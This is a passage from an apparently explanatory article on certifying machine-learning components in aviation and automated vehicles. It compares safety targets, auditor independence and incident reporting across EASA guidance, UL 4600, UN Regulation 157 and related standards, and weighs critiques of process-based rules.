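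A single cause could make both branches fail in this system, such as the aircraft's own shadow, which was missing from the network's training images. An audit that did not list the sun's position would miss the gap, and the monitor might miss the resulting errors. Suppose the network fails on 1% of runs and the monitor misses 1% of failures in tests. The safety case might then include a rate of one undetected failure in 10,000 runs. If shadows cause all the failures in operation and the monitor cannot detect any of them, the actual rate is one in 100.

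### Targets, independent checks and reports

The table compares the documents by what they require.

| Document | Numerical safety target | Independent auditor | Information from operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Developer sets the metrics; aircraft-level targets still apply | The authority reviews the evidence | Recordings for airlines, developers and investigators |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Set for each system | The authority decides whether to accept the evidence | Focuses on development |
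| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Company sets and justifies it | No outside auditor required | Company monitors its vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Company sets and justifies it | Required, but may be an employee | Company tracks safety indicators |
| UN Regulation 157 | Limits for particular manoeuvres | Approval authority or its technical service | Manufacturer reports critical incidents |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | User sets data-quality thresholds | No outside auditor required | Company manages data quality over time |
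| EU AI Act, Article 10 | None | Depends on the product | Separate articles cover incident reports |

European vehicle law contains one overall safety figure. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), which manufacturers may use as an indicative criterion. A fleet would need to run for about 30 million hours without a death to support that rate with 95% confidence from operation alone. The figure covers the whole vehicle, so it does not determine how good a monitor has to be.

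Independence can mean several things. EASA's requirement for independent data sets applies to the records, not the people who check them. UL 4600's internal assessor may be outside the project manager's control but still depend on the same employer. Even an outside auditor may start from the developer's list of conditions and repeat its omissions. An audit would be stronger if outsiders wrote their own list and collected their own test data.

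### Do process rules certify paperwork?

Most of these documents regulate how developers work and what they record, but leave developers to justify how safe the result has to be. Critics object that a company can complete every required step and still have an unsafe system. In 2006, for example, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the relevant dangers and had become a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. A company hired as an independent adviser had supported approving the safety case.

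In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the two input monitors seem to provide what EASA asks for, but the network was wrong on the images they accepted almost as often as without them. EASA's other objectives would probably stop such an inaccurate network, but checking the input-monitoring objective alone would not reveal that the monitors had hardly helped.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, criticizes EASA for making the operational design domain central to its guidance without giving developers further help in defining it. Two companies could therefore define very different domains and both report that their data is complete.

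Defenders of process rules reply that nobody can yet prove safety directly. A new vehicle can't accumulate 30 million hours before approval, and a major software update may make the earlier hours less relevant. Requirements on data, testing and change control at least remove known causes of failure. Aviation's record also supports this approach. Valentin and colleagues estimate that commercial aviation, with roughly 40 million flights a year, has a fatal accident rate within a factor of 10 to 100 of the one-in-a-billion target.

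That record is weaker evidence for learned components, because it comes from systems whose behaviour engineers could specify and trace to individual requirements. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard partly allows for this by excluding the most dangerous functions. The exclusion is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, because it limits the possible harm, but it leaves the hardest cases without a standard.

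The critics have the better argument about what companies should disclose. A regulator can ask how many errors a monitor missed, how many correct outputs it rejected, and how many independent failures the test contained, even if there is no scientific basis for a universal pass mark. NHTSA asked Tesla for similar counts after a series of crashes. Aviation and vehicle authorities could request such counts before approval and have someone other than the developer choose part of the test.
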